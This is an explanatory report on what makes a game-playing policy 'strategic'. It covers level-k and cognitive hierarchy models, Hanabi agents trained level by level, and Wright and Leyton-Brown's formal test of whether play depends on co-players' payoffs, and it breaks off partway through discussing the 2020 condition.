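# Which multi-agent learning policies count as strategic, and how to test for opponent modelling

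## Games, policies and the word "strategic"

In multi-agent learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn to act in a shared setting where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Examples include automated trading, driving in traffic and most card games. The field takes much of its vocabulary from game theory, including the distinction between strategic and non-strategic agents. A strategic agent, in the usual sense, forms beliefs about what the other agents will do and acts on those beliefs. Researchers often call forming these beliefs "opponent modelling", even when the other agent is a partner. "Co-player" is the neutral word for any other agent in the game.

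The word "strategic" causes little trouble when applied to people, since a poker player can explain why she folded. A trained neural network gives no such explanation, or none that anybody should take at face value, and the same move can come from a belief about the co-player or from a habit that happens to earn reward. Deciding which learned policies are strategic, and what evidence would show it, therefore requires some definitions first.

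### One-shot games

A normal-form game has a finite set of players and, for each player, a finite set of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. The players choose simultaneously and only once. A two-player game can be written as a table.

In two games, Row plays T (top) or B (bottom) and Column plays L (left) or R (right). Row gets 1 at (T, L) and (B, R), and 0 otherwise. Column gets the same amount as Row, plus a bonus of 2 for playing L in game 1 or R in game 2. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

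| Game 1 | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

| Game 2 | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Row's payoffs are the same in both tables, and only Column's differ. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2018), the main attempt to define "strategic" mathematically, uses a pair of games built the same way in one of its proofs.

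Players may also randomise. Textbooks call a probability distribution over a player's actions a mixed strategy. Wright and Leyton-Brown avoid the term because they would otherwise be discussing the strategies of nonstrategic agents, and this report uses "mixed play" for the same reason. The payoff from mixed play is the expected payoff, which is the average of the payoffs from the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

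One action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the co-player does. Weak dominance, as *Uncommon Belief in Rationality* (2024) defines it, requires only that the dominated action is never better and sometimes worse. In game 1, L strictly dominates R for Column, and in game 2, R strictly dominates L. A mix of actions can also dominate. Suppose a player has a safe action with a payoff of 1, a second action with a payoff of 3 if the co-player goes left and 0 otherwise, and a third with a payoff of 3 if the co-player goes right and 0 otherwise. Neither risky action dominates the safe one by itself, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an average payoff of 1.5 whatever the co-player does, so the mix strictly dominates the safe action.

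A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff given a belief, which is a probability distribution over the co-players' actions. The belief need not be correct. In a Nash equilibrium, every player best responds to what the others actually do, which in effect requires correct beliefs. The only equilibrium is (T, L) in game 1 and (B, R) in game 2.

Exact best response is a poor description of most real players, who make mistakes, and make more of them when mistakes are cheap. Quantal best response builds this in. If u(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the player's belief, the player chooses a with probability

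exp(λ · u(a)) / Σ exp(λ · u(a′)),

where the sum runs over all of the player's actions a′. The number λ is the precision. At λ = 0 the player picks uniformly at random, and as λ grows the probability of any action that is not a best response shrinks to zero. With two actions worth 1 and 0, a precision of 1 gives the better action a probability of about 0.73, and a precision of 5 gives it about 0.99.

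The formula depends only on differences in payoff, so adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing, but multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. A fitted λ is therefore meaningful only relative to the units of the payoffs. At any finite λ, every action keeps some probability, even a strictly dominated one, though that probability is small if the loss is large. Wright and Leyton-Brown show that if an action pays at least z less than some other action whatever the co-player does, its probability stays below exp(−λz).

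### Games that go on

Learning agents seldom play a game just once with the payoff table in view. In a repeated game, the same players play the same normal-form game many times, and each can base its next action on what happened before. A famous example is tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's last move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, adds a state, such as the positions of all the cars at a junction. The players' joint action affects which state comes next, and the payoffs depend on the state. Each player often sees only part of the state.

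The one-shot definitions are still useful here. Poupart (2026), in lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, describes each state of a Markov game as a normal-form game in which a player's payoff for a joint action is its Q-value, roughly the total reward the player can expect from then on. That reward depends on how everybody will play later, so the payoffs shift while the players are still learning.

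An agent in such a game acts according to a policy, a function from what the agent has observed so far to probabilities over its next action. People call policies "strategic", but they also use the word for two other kinds of thing, and switching between these uses causes much confusion.

Wright and Leyton-Brown apply the word "strategic" to behavioural models. A behavioural model takes any finite normal-form game as input, including every player's payoffs, and returns one player's probabilities over actions. A policy usually can't take a payoff table as input. It receives camera images, cards or a record of past moves, and it may have been trained in only one game.

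The third object is the learning rule, the procedure that changes a policy from experience. Independent Q-learning is the simplest example. Poupart introduces it as the naive approach, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent learning algorithm as if its co-players were part of the environment. The agent estimates the reward from each action and adjusts the estimate after each reward. No part of the procedure represents the co-player. However, the simplicity of a learning rule is not a reliable guide to the policy it produces. The policy may fit the co-player's habits closely, because those habits shaped the rewards. A rule this simple, applied to a network with memory and a varied set of co-players, can also produce a policy that identifies which of them it is facing.

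This distinction affects how to test whether Row's play would change if only Column's payoffs changed, as they do between games 1 and 2. With a behavioural model, an experimenter can compute the function for both games and compare the results. A policy trained only in game 1 can't be tested this directly, because Column's payoffs were never among its observations. The experimenter has to add them to the observations or train a new policy in game 2. If they train a new policy, any difference between the two policies is evidence about the learning rule as much as about either policy.

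### Two meanings of the word

According to Wright and Leyton-Brown, most of the literature calls agents strategic if they maximise their own payoff given explicit probabilistic beliefs about others' actions, and nonstrategic if they follow some fixed rule, such as telling the truth or choosing at random. The term used to be narrower. In 1984, Bernheim and Pearce each used it to mean fully rational, which leads to an endless regress, because if I take you to be rational, I need beliefs about your beliefs about me, and so on. Hardly anyone requires that now, and an agent that reasons only one or two steps about its co-players also counts as strategic. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models define such agents by starting from a nonstrategic behaviour, called level-0, and adding steps of reasoning.

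Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) note that some authors use the word differently, calling an agent strategic if it considers the effects of its own actions at all when deciding how to maximise its payoff. In this usage the opposite of strategic is myopic, and the distinction applies even when there is only one agent. A delivery robot that goes out of its way to recharge before a long trip is strategic in this sense even if it never meets another agent.

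This second sense does little to distinguish between learned policies, because reinforcement learning normally trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible over the long run, and a successful policy will therefore tend to take the later effects of its actions into account. The risk is confusing the two senses. A policy that gives up reward now for more reward later has shown some foresight, but it could do so with no other agent present, so foresight alone is not evidence of a belief about a co-player.

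### The same rule, written two ways

Suppose then that "strategic" means acting on beliefs about the co-players. Checking whether a policy's rule contains such beliefs is not a valid test, as a very simple rule shows.

Under the maxmax rule, a player chooses the action that could give them their highest possible payoff, picking at random if several could. The rule uses only the player's own payoffs and no beliefs. But Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that it is also a best response to the optimistic belief that the co-players will do whatever allows that payoff. An agent with this belief and an agent with no beliefs make the same choice in every game if they treat ties the same way, so no record of play could distinguish them.

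The problem extends beyond maxmax, and the Wald–Pearce lemma gives its exact extent. As de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) state it in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, the actions that are never a best response to any belief are precisely those that some mixed play strictly dominates. Every other action is therefore a best response to some belief. The safe action from earlier is strictly dominated. If the co-player goes left with probability q, the two risky actions earn 3q and 3(1 − q), and at least one of these is always 1.5 or more, so the safe payoff of 1 is never the best. The condition for mixed play is slightly stricter. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) states that, for two players, a single belief has to make every action in the mix a best response.

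Allowing for noise makes more play consistent with some belief. If each of two actions beats the other against something the co-player might do, the difference between their expected payoffs moves continuously from negative to positive as the belief varies. A large precision λ magnifies even a small difference, so any mix that gives both actions some probability is a quantal best response to some belief, provided λ is large enough. An analyst who may choose both the belief and λ after seeing the play can explain all of it as a response to beliefs.

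Long sequences of actions are harder to explain away than single ones, but by less than one might expect. De Oliveira and Lamba ask when an analyst who knows an agent's payoffs, but not its information, can rule out that the agent was rational and learning as it went. In their first example, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, at a cost of 1 each, and the project returns 4 if conditions turn out well and nothing if they do not. She pays for the first round and then pulls out, which loses 1 for certain, when staying out would have lost nothing. This looks like incompetence, but both decisions would be sensible if she had received good news before the first round and bad news after it.

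The criterion does rule out some behaviour. In another example, a firm chooses between two technologies, one of which will yield 5 and the other 3. It may wait before choosing, but waiting multiplies its payoff by a factor δ. Choosing by coin toss today earns 4 on average and waiting earns at most 5δ, so no information can justify waiting if δ is below 4/5. Data on many agents also help. If more than two-thirds of a large group of executives pay for one round and then withdraw, the rational explanation fails, because each withdrawal loses 1, each success gains 2, and the average executive would have done better never to invest.

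These results concern an unknown state of the world and rest on the assumption that the agent's actions do not affect the information it receives. That assumption suits a co-player with a fixed hidden plan. A co-player who reacts to the agent's actions violates it, so the bounds do not directly apply to two policies that adapt to each other.

The rewriting also works in the opposite direction. GameNet is a neural network that Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown built in 2016 to predict how people play normal-form games. Its first part was meant to supply only nonstrategic starting behaviour, and later layers were meant to reason about other players. But *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) gives weights with which the first part alone computes a quantal best response to a maxmax co-player, in every game whose payoffs stay within fixed bounds and differ from one another by some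 minimum gap. The first layer finds the highest payoff the co-player could get from each of its actions. The second compares these payoffs and puts ones in the column of the winning action and zeros everywhere else. The third keeps the player's own payoffs in that column and removes the rest, and the output step turns what remains into probabilities by the quantal formula. The network uses the column of ones as a prediction of the co-player's move, although nobody labelled it as one. D'Eon and colleagues chose these weights by hand, so the proof shows what such a network can compute but not what training would lead it to compute.

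The way a rule is worded therefore doesn't show whether it is strategic. Still, the optimistic belief behind maxmax is suspicious, because it would stay the same whatever the co-player stood to gain or lose, and people don't usually predict each other that way. Wright and Leyton-Brown start from this observation and ask what one would have to know about the game, including the co-players' payoffs, to compute the rule.

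## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

Wright and Leyton-Brown had in mind models in which players reason about one another for a few steps and then stop. Such models are common in behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games. Counting the steps only makes sense if the level-0 player, where the count starts, is nonstrategic.

### Two ways to count steps

A level-k model gives each player a level, which is a whole number starting from 0. A level-0 player follows a nonstrategic rule, usually a uniformly random choice. A level-1 player best responds to the belief that everyone else is level-0, a level-2 player best responds to the belief that everyone else is level-1, and so on. If s⁰ is the level-0 behaviour, then for every k from 1 upwards

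sᵏ = best response to sᵏ⁻¹,

and a player with several best responses picks among them at random. A population usually contains several levels, so the model's prediction for a population is the average of the levels' behaviour, weighted by how common each level is.

The cognitive hierarchy model changes only the beliefs. A level-k player no longer thinks that everybody is exactly one step behind, but that the others are spread over all the levels from 0 to k − 1. If f(j) is the true share of level-j players in the population, the level-k player gives level j the weight

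f(j) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)).

The player therefore judges the relative frequencies of the lower levels correctly but wrongly assumes that nobody else reasons as far as it does. Most applications assume that the shares of players at each level follow a Poisson distribution, f(j) = e^(−τ) τʲ / j!, so the only parameter to estimate is the average level τ. The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models agree on levels 0 and 1 and can differ from level 2 onwards.

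Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, trace the history of these models. In 1995, Nagel ran the first laboratory experiment designed to study this kind of reasoning, and Stahl and Wilson were the first to estimate a model in which players respond to a mixture of lower-level players (and equilibrium players). Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta applied level-k to a range of one-shot games in 2001, and Camerer, Ho and Chong introduced the cognitive hierarchy model in 2004.

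Nagel's experiment used a guessing game. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, say two thirds. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3, and a level-2 player guesses two thirds of that, or 22.2. (This ignores the effect of a player's own guess on the average, which is small in a large group.) In the cognitive hierarchy model, if the average level τ is 1.5, level-1 players are 1.5 times as common as level-0 players, so a level-2 player gives levels 0 and 1 the weights 0.4 and 0.6. It expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of that, or 26.7.

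| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 22.4 |

The level-k guesses keep falling towards 0, the only equilibrium. The cognitive hierarchy guesses settle near 22.3, the winning number in a population with these shares, because higher levels have nearly correct beliefs about everybody else.

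A higher level in the level-k model does not guarantee better play. If the population consists of level-k players with the same Poisson shares, the average guess is 30.3 and the winning number is 20.2. The level-2 player comes closest, and the level-6 player, who guesses 4.4, does worse than the level-1 player.

A player's level can reflect their beliefs about the other players rather than their reasoning ability. Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, treats a level as information that restricts what the player believes about the others. Adding such restrictions to the usual assumption of common belief in rationality gives the same play as the cognitive hierarchy model in almost all one-shot games. For example, when players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess between 0 and 100, a player who guesses 33.3 may be able to reason further but expect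 the others to guess at random.

### Adding noise, and the running example

Both models have quantal versions, in which each level from 1 upwards plays a quantal best response to its belief instead of an exact one. Wright and Leyton-Brown trace these versions to work by Stahl and Wilson in 1994. In quantal level-k, u(a) in the quantal formula is the expected payoff of action a against level-(k − 1) co-players, so each level responds to a noisy version of the level below.

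The two games from the previous section illustrate the levels. Row's payoffs are the same in both games, but Column gets a bonus of 2 for playing L in game 1 and R in game 2. A level-0 player here chooses uniformly at random. A level-1 Row expects Column to play this way, so it is indifferent between T and B, which each have an expected payoff of 0.5 in both games. A level-1 Column expects Row to play randomly, so it chooses the action with the bonus. In game 1, its expected payoff is 2.5 from L and 0.5 from R. A level-2 Row expects Column to choose the bonus action, so it plays T in game 1 and B in game 2.

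A level-2 Row in the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 makes the same choices. It assigns probability 0.4 to Column choosing at random, but in game 1 it expects L with probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8, which is high enough to leave its choice unchanged.

With quantal responses and λ = 1, a level-1 Column plays L in game 1 with probability 0.88. T is then worth 0.88 to a level-2 Row and B is worth 0.12, so Row plays T with probability 0.68. In game 2 the two values are reversed, and Row plays T with probability 0.32. Quantal cognitive hierarchy with the same λ and τ gives probabilities for T of 0.61 in game 1 and 0.39 in game 2, because Row's uncertainty about Column adds to the noise. Row still plays T more often in game 1 than in game 2, but the difference is smaller.

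### Everything rests on level-0

Every number above is calculated by applying the same operation repeatedly to the level-0 behaviour, so changing level-0 changes all the other levels. Suppose level-0 players in the guessing game like big numbers and average 75. Level-1 players then guess 50 and level-2 players guess 33.3. A guess of 33.3 therefore takes one step of reasoning if level-0 players average 50, as assumed earlier, but two if they average 75, so we can't infer a player's level from the guess alone.

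The choice of level-0 rule also affects which levels respond to the co-player's payoffs. Suppose level-0 players follow the maxmax rule, choosing the action that could give them their highest payoff, instead of playing randomly. A level-0 Column then plays L in game 1 and R in game 2, where it could get 3. A level-1 Row expects this and plays T in game 1 and B in game 2. Row therefore makes the switch with one step of reasoning, rather than the two it needs when level-0 is random.

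A more serious problem is that a flexible level-0 can make the model understate every player's level of reasoning. As the previous section described, the part of GameNet meant to supply starting behaviour could compute a quantal best response on its own. If a fitted level-0 does this, the model's "level-1" player is already responding to a player who reasons about others.

Lin and Palfrey defend uniform randomisation as the level-0 rule because it applies to every game in the same way and is a neutral assumption when nothing is known about how nonstrategic players behave. These are good reasons to adopt it as a convention, but they are not evidence that anybody plays this way. Wright and Leyton-Brown report that richer level-0 rules often predict human play substantially better.

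### What breaks when players take turns

The models described so far are for games in which all players move at once. In a game with several moves, a level-2 player in the level-k model starts out certain that the co-player is level-1. If the co-player then does something no level-1 player would do, that belief is proved wrong, and the model doesn't specify what the level-2 player should believe next.

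Lin and Palfrey avoid the problem by starting from the cognitive hierarchy model. In their dynamic version, a player begins with the usual weights on the lower levels and updates them by Bayes' rule after each move. Level-0 players might make any move, so no move has zero probability and the updated beliefs are always defined. Once a move rules out a level above 0, that level's weight stays at zero. Otherwise, a co-player can come to look more or less sophisticated as play goes on.

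The centipede game illustrates the updating. Two players take turns, and the mover either takes the larger share, which ends the game, or passes, which makes both shares grow. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses versions with six stages. In one of them, whoever takes at stage j gets 1 + 0.8(j − 1), and the other player gets 1 less. If nobody ever takes, player 1 gets 5.8 and player 2 gets 4.8. In equilibrium player 1 takes immediately, although both players would earn far more by passing for a while.

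A level-1 player 2 thinks that player 1 is choosing at random, so it passes at stages 2 and 4 in the hope of a larger share, and takes at stage 6, where taking gives it 5.0 and passing gives it 4.8. With τ = 1.5 again, a level-2 player 1 starts with weights of 0.4 on level-0 and 0.6 on level-1. If play reaches stage 5, player 2 has passed twice. A level-1 player always does this, and a random player does it a quarter of the time, so the weight on level-0 falls from 0.4 to 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. Player 1 now expects player 2 to take at stage 6 with probability 0.93. Its expected payoff is about 4.13 from passing and 4.2 from taking, so it takes. With its original weights, it would have valued passing at 4.36 and passed.

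Schipper and Zhou (2023), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, repair the level-k model instead. In their strong level-k thinking, a player attributes to the co-player the highest level below its own that is consistent with the moves so far. They suggest this may suit unfamiliar situations better than the cognitive hierarchy model, because that model assumes players know how common the lower levels are, which they could only have learned from experience.

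### The same game, written differently

The dynamic model has an odd property, which a variant of the centipede game illustrates. In this variant, the players write down in advance whether they will take at their first, second or third opportunity, or never. Every pair of plans leads to the same payoffs as in the original game, and standard theory still predicts that player 1 takes immediately.

However, a random player that moves stage by stage takes at its first opportunity with probability 1/2 and passes all three times with probability only 1/8, while one that picks among the four plans chooses each with probability 1/4. Having the random player pick a plan narrowly changes the best choice for a level-2 player 1. Planning to take at stage 5 is then worth 3.68 and planning never to take is worth 3.70, so it never takes. Lin and Palfrey prove that, in a wide class of centipede games, players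 take earlier when they move in turn than when they choose plans.

*Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form* (Battigalli, 2026) isolates the cause with a smaller example. Player 1 can stop, which gives both players 2, or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 makes two choices in a row, and both players get 7 if both choices are right and 0 otherwise. A player 2 who tosses a coin for each choice gets both right with probability 1/4. Continuing then has an expected payoff of 7/4, less than 2, so a level-1 player 1 stops. Merging the two choices into one gives player 2 three options: get the first choice wrong, get only the second wrong, or get both right. A player 2 who picks among these at random gets both right with probability 1/3, which raises the expected payoff of continuing to 7/3, so a level-1 player 1 continues.

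Battigalli shows that the difference comes only from how level-0 is described. A full plan for player 2 specifies both choices, even if player 2 plans to get the first one wrong and so never reach the second. There are four such plans, and choosing among them at random is equivalent to tossing a coin at each move. The two plans with a wrong first choice differ only in an instruction that is never used, so merging them leaves three plans. Treating those three as equally likely gives the merged plan a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2, which is a different assumption about random players. The difference disappears if the modeller keeps the merged plan's probability at 1/2.

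The level-k model has the same problem at level 1 when level-0 play is random. From level 2 upwards, it must also account for surprising moves, so even full plans do not guarantee the same play in both forms, as Battigalli notes in a longer working-paper version.

People show a similar effect, which is a reason not to dismiss it as a defect of the model. Hu, Lin and colleagues had the same subjects play six centipede games in three ways: moving in turn, choosing a short plan, and filling in a full plan. In all six games the subjects took later with short plans, as the dynamic model predicts. The model predicts no difference between full plans and moving in turn, and the subjects showed no significant difference in five of the six games. The model fitted the sizes of the effects less well until the researchers added quantal responses. Lin (2025), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games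 of Incomplete Information*, also finds significant differences between two equivalent versions of the dirty-faces game, in which players must infer something about themselves from what others do.

I would not treat these results as proof that people reason in levels, because some models without levels also allow play to depend on the form of the game.

### Agents trained level by level

Lin and Palfrey describe the standard level-k model as best suited to people playing a game for the first time. A trained policy may have played its game millions of times, and ordinary training doesn't assign it a level. But researchers can assign levels by controlling which partners an agent trains with, as they have done in the card game Hanabi.

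In the cooperative game Hanabi, players try to build five stacks of cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees everybody's cards except their own, so they depend on a limited supply of hints. In self-play, where copies of an agent train together, the agents tend to develop private codes. A hint about colour might come to mean "play your newest card", and agents from another training run will settle on a different code. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) reports a large effect from such mismatches. Its trained policies averaged 23.97 points when each played with itself and 6.26 when they played with one another.

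*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu et al., 2022) uses levels to prevent agents from developing private codes. The level-0 agent picks a legal move at random. Its moves carry no hidden message, so the level-1 agent that trains with it can only use what the hints literally reveal. The level-2 agent trains with the level-1 agent, and so on. In principle, two teams that start from the same level-0 agent should arrive at compatible agents without having met. However, the level-0 agent's behaviour depends on how the game is implemented, because a random player hints more often if the interface lists more separate hints.

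An earlier attempt in Hanabi to train the levels one after another had failed. Cui and colleagues found that each agent fitted itself too closely to the fixed agent below it, which brought the arbitrary codes back. They therefore trained all the levels at the same time and regularly gave each agent the latest version of its partner, because a changing partner is harder to overfit. The agent they used in play was trained last, to respond to the whole set of levels, with most of the weight on the top two. They report that it worked well with independently trained agents and set a new record when paired with a model they had trained on 208,974 online games to imitate human players. This is encouraging, although the record was not set with actual people.

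Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, identify a limitation of this kind of hierarchy. A level-1 agent expects a random partner for the rest of the game as well, so it has little reason to spend a scarce hint on somebody who will ignore it. Their method separates the past from the future. The agent interprets all past moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had made them, but expects that it and its partners will follow the new policy, π₁, from then on. If Q(a) is the expected total reward from action a on these assumptions, then

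π₁(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/T),

which is the quantal formula with λ = 1/T.

If π₀ is random and a partner says that a card is green, the agent learns only that the card is green, because a random player could have given that hint whatever other cards it saw. The agent still learns to give useful hints, because its partner will respond to them sensibly. Hu, Lerer and colleagues prove that each π₀ and T lead to exactly one π₁, so separate training runs should in principle agree. Their agents scored 20.92 in Hanabi without relying on any conventions.

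Repeating the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀ gives a level-2 agent, which does read meaning into moves. If a partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner probably knows something against it. A level in off-belief learning measures how much the agent reads into past moves, so it is not equivalent to a level in a cognitive hierarchy. Even a level-1 agent has sophisticated expectations about the future. In turn-based games where everybody sees everything, off-belief learning reaches the best policy at level 1, whereas a cognitive hierarchy may need as many levels as the game has moves.

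Another approach, recursive-reasoning reinforcement learning, puts the levels inside a single agent. The agent predicts its co-player using a model that may contain a model of the agent, and so on down to a fixed depth. The designer builds opponent modelling into the program, but whether the finished agent relies on those predictions is still an open question.

In the Hanabi experiments, an agent's level describes the partner it trained with and does not show that it models that partner. Cui and colleagues trained each level with independent Q-learning, which treats the partner as part of the environment. A level-3 agent learned which actions earn reward when playing with a level-2 agent, but its network did not need to contain a model of that agent, let alone of that agent's model of level-1. Off-belief learning does use an explicit belief about the partner's past moves to compute the training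 target, but this is also part of training and is not evidence that the trained agent models its partner.

An agent that was not trained level by level has no clearly defined level. Self-play, for example, starts with an untrained network that plays more or less at random, and each update responds to a slightly older version of the same policy. One might say that the agent climbs through levels as it learns, but the levels have no clear boundaries. Calling the finished policy "level-2" therefore means choosing a level-0 for it after the fact.

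## A formal test: does play depend on the other players' payoffs?

A player who predicts its co-players' moves from what they stand to gain has to know their payoffs. If its play would stay the same whatever those payoffs were, it can't be making such predictions, no matter how its rule is described. Wright and Leyton-Brown base their definition of strategic play on this idea. Their August 2020 text gives the simplest version, and a 2022 revision fixes some of its weaknesses.

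### Two conditions

In the 2020 text, a behavioural model is strategic if it is both other responsive and dominance responsive.

A model is other responsive if it plays differently in at least one pair of games that differ only in the co-players' payoffs. Games 1 and 2 are such a pair. A level-2 Row plays T in Game 1 and B in Game 2, so level-2 play is other responsive.

Dominance responsiveness is a minimal form of concern for one's own payoffs. Suppose an action strictly dominates all the others in one game but is strictly dominated by some other action in a second game of the same size. A dominance-responsive model must play the two games differently. It need not choose a dominant action in either game, and the games may differ in every other respect. The condition excludes, for example, a pure altruist who looks only at Column's payoffs. The altruist is other responsive, but Wright and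 Leyton-Brown think it unreasonable to call an agent strategic if it ignores its own payoffs.

One pair of games can prove that a model is other responsive, but no finite number of pairs can prove that it isn't, because its play might change in the next pair. Showing that it isn't takes an argument about how the model works. For dominance responsiveness, a single pair can prove that a model fails the condition, but not that it meets it.

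### One number per outcome

A strategic player has to keep track of two things about each outcome: its own payoff and the payoffs of the others. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore look for nonstrategic rules among those that keep only one number per outcome. They call a model elementary if it works in two steps. It first applies the same function φ to the payoffs in each cell of the table, which gives every outcome a single score. It then computes its probabilities from the table of scores alone, so that

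f(G) = h(Φ(G)),

where G is the game, Φ(G) is the table of scores and h can be any function at all. Their own word for the score is "potential", which has a different meaning in the theory of potential games.

Five rules that the same two researchers had earlier proposed as level-0 behaviour fit this form. Three use the player's own payoff as the score and differ only in h. Maxmax picks the action with the highest possible payoff, and maxmin picks the one with the highest worst-case payoff. Minimax regret compares each payoff with the most the player could have earned against the same co-player move, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

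These rules can select different actions. Suppose action A yields 9 if the co-player goes left and 0 if it goes right, B yields 4 either way, and C yields 6 for left and 3 for right. Maxmax selects A and maxmin selects B. Minimax regret selects C, because its largest shortfall from the best available payoff is 3 (6 instead of 9), compared with 4 for A (0 instead of 4) and 5 for B (4 instead of 9).

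The other two rules also use the co-player's payoffs. The welfare rule's score is the sum of the players' payoffs, and it picks an action that could lead to the largest sum. The fairness rule's score is the gap between the players' payoffs, and it picks an action that could lead to the smallest gap. All five rules break ties at random.

| Rule | Outcome score | Row in game 1 | Row in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
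| Maxmax | Own payoff | T or B at random | T or B at random |
| Maxmin | Own payoff | T or B at random | T or B at random |
| Minimax regret | Own payoff | T or B at random | T or B at random |
| Welfare | Sum of payoffs | T | B |
| Fairness | Gap between payoffs | T or B at random | T or B at random |

The sums in game 1 are 4 at (T, L), 2 at (B, L) and (B, R), and 0 at (T, R), so the welfare rule plays T. In game 2 the sum of 4 is at (B, R), so the rule switches to B. The rule is therefore other responsive, like level-2 play.

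The fairness rule is also other responsive, although it plays at random in both games. If Column's payoff at (T, R) in game 1 rises from 0 to 5, the only outcome without a gap is (B, R), and the rule plays B. An experimenter who had tested only games 1 and 2 would have classed it with maxmax.

### Hiding two payoffs in one number

A single number per outcome can encode every player's payoff, because a real number has infinitely many digits. For example, payoffs of 12.34 and 56.78 can be combined into the score 1526.3748 by taking digits from each in turn. Economists call this dimension smuggling. The function h can then separate the digits, recover the whole payoff table and compute a level-2 response. If φ could encode payoffs this way, every behavioural model would be elementary.

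Wright and Leyton-Brown rule out this encoding with a condition on φ. The score may depend on only one player's payoff, which they call dictatorial. Otherwise, for each player, there must be two payoff vectors that have the same score but give that player different payoffs. The sum meets this condition, because (3, 1) and (0, 4) both score 4. Interleaving the digits does not, because different payoff vectors always produce different scores.

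### The 2020 proof

The 2020 paper's main theorem is that a dominance-responsive model is strategic if and only if it is not elementary.

To prove that no elementary model is strategic, suppose that one is. If its score is the player's own payoff, changing only the co-players' payoffs leaves its table of scores unchanged. The model then plays the same way, so it is not other responsive.

If the score is anything else, there are two payoff vectors with the same score but different payoffs for Row. If the score is the sum of the payoffs, for example, (3, 1) and (0, 4) both score 4, but Row gets 3 in the first and 0 in the second. These two vectors are enough to build two games.

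| Game 3 | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| B | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

| Game 4 | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| B | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |

T strictly dominates B for Row in game 3, and B strictly dominates T in game 4, so a dominance-responsive model must play the two games differently. But every cell in both games has a score of 4, so the model receives the same table for both and must play them the same way. This contradicts the assumption that it was strategic. The same construction works for a score that depends only on Column's payoff, since two payoff vectors can have the same payoff for Column and different payoffs for Row.

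Conversely, a dominance-responsive model that is not strategic must fail the other condition, so its play never depends on the co-players' payoffs. Let the score be the player's own payoff, and let h fill in zeros for everyone else's payoffs and run the original model on the resulting game. The zeros don't change the model's play, so the model is elementary.

The converse holds almost by definition. The class of elementary models therefore adds little for players who care about their own payoffs, since among them "elementary" just means "ignores the co-players' payoffs". The welfare and fairness rules make the class interesting, but they are not dominance responsive, so the theorem's equivalence does not cover them.

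The other direction is more useful in practice. Writing a rule as a function of suitable scores proves that it is nonstrategic in every game, so there is no need to test any games or rule out every possible rewriting in terms of beliefs. The proof also covers a neural network restricted to this form, whatever weights it learns. D'Eon and colleagues designed ElementaryNet this way.

### Rules that meet only one condition

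The welfare rule changes its play between games 1 and 2 just as a level-2 player does, so only its lack of self-concern makes it nonstrategic. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, but the sum of payoffs is largest when both cooperate, so the welfare rule cooperates. It also cooperates in games where cooperation is the dominant action and leads to the largest sum. Playing the same way in both cases violates dominance responsiveness.

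A level-1 Row player assumes that Column is a uniformly random level-0 player, so it averages its own payoffs across the columns and picks the row with the highest average. Its choice depends on its own payoffs but not on Column's. The model is therefore elementary, and so nonstrategic, even though it best responds to an explicit belief and most of the literature would call it strategic.

This explains the odd wording of a theorem in the 2020 text, which states that the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models are strategic for agents of "level 1 or level 2 (and higher)". Strategic play begins at level 1 if level-0 players react to their own payoffs, as they do under maxmax, and at level 2 if they don't, as with random play. Wright and Leyton-Brown state this dependence on the level-0 rule outright in the 2022 revision.

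The definition counts a player who expects Column to choose at random, and acts on that belief, as non-strategic. One can object that this player does act on a belief about Column, but the belief leads to the same choice in every game as the rule "pick the row with the best average", which somebody who had never thought about Column could follow. The belief also doesn't help predict what any particular co-player will do.

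A stronger objection is that a player can learn a co-player's habits by watching it, without knowing its payoffs. The definition doesn't cover such a player, because a behavioural model doesn't observe past play. The question of whether such a player counts as strategic arises again for policies that observe histories.

### Was the 2020 condition too easy to satisfy?

The ban on smuggling is a weak condition. In a two-player game, a score satisfies it by giving the same value to just one pair of payoff vectors that differ in both players' payoffs. A score could distinguish every pair of payoff vectors except (0, 0) and (1, 1) and still pass. The function h could then recover the payoffs in almost any game and play like a level-2 player.

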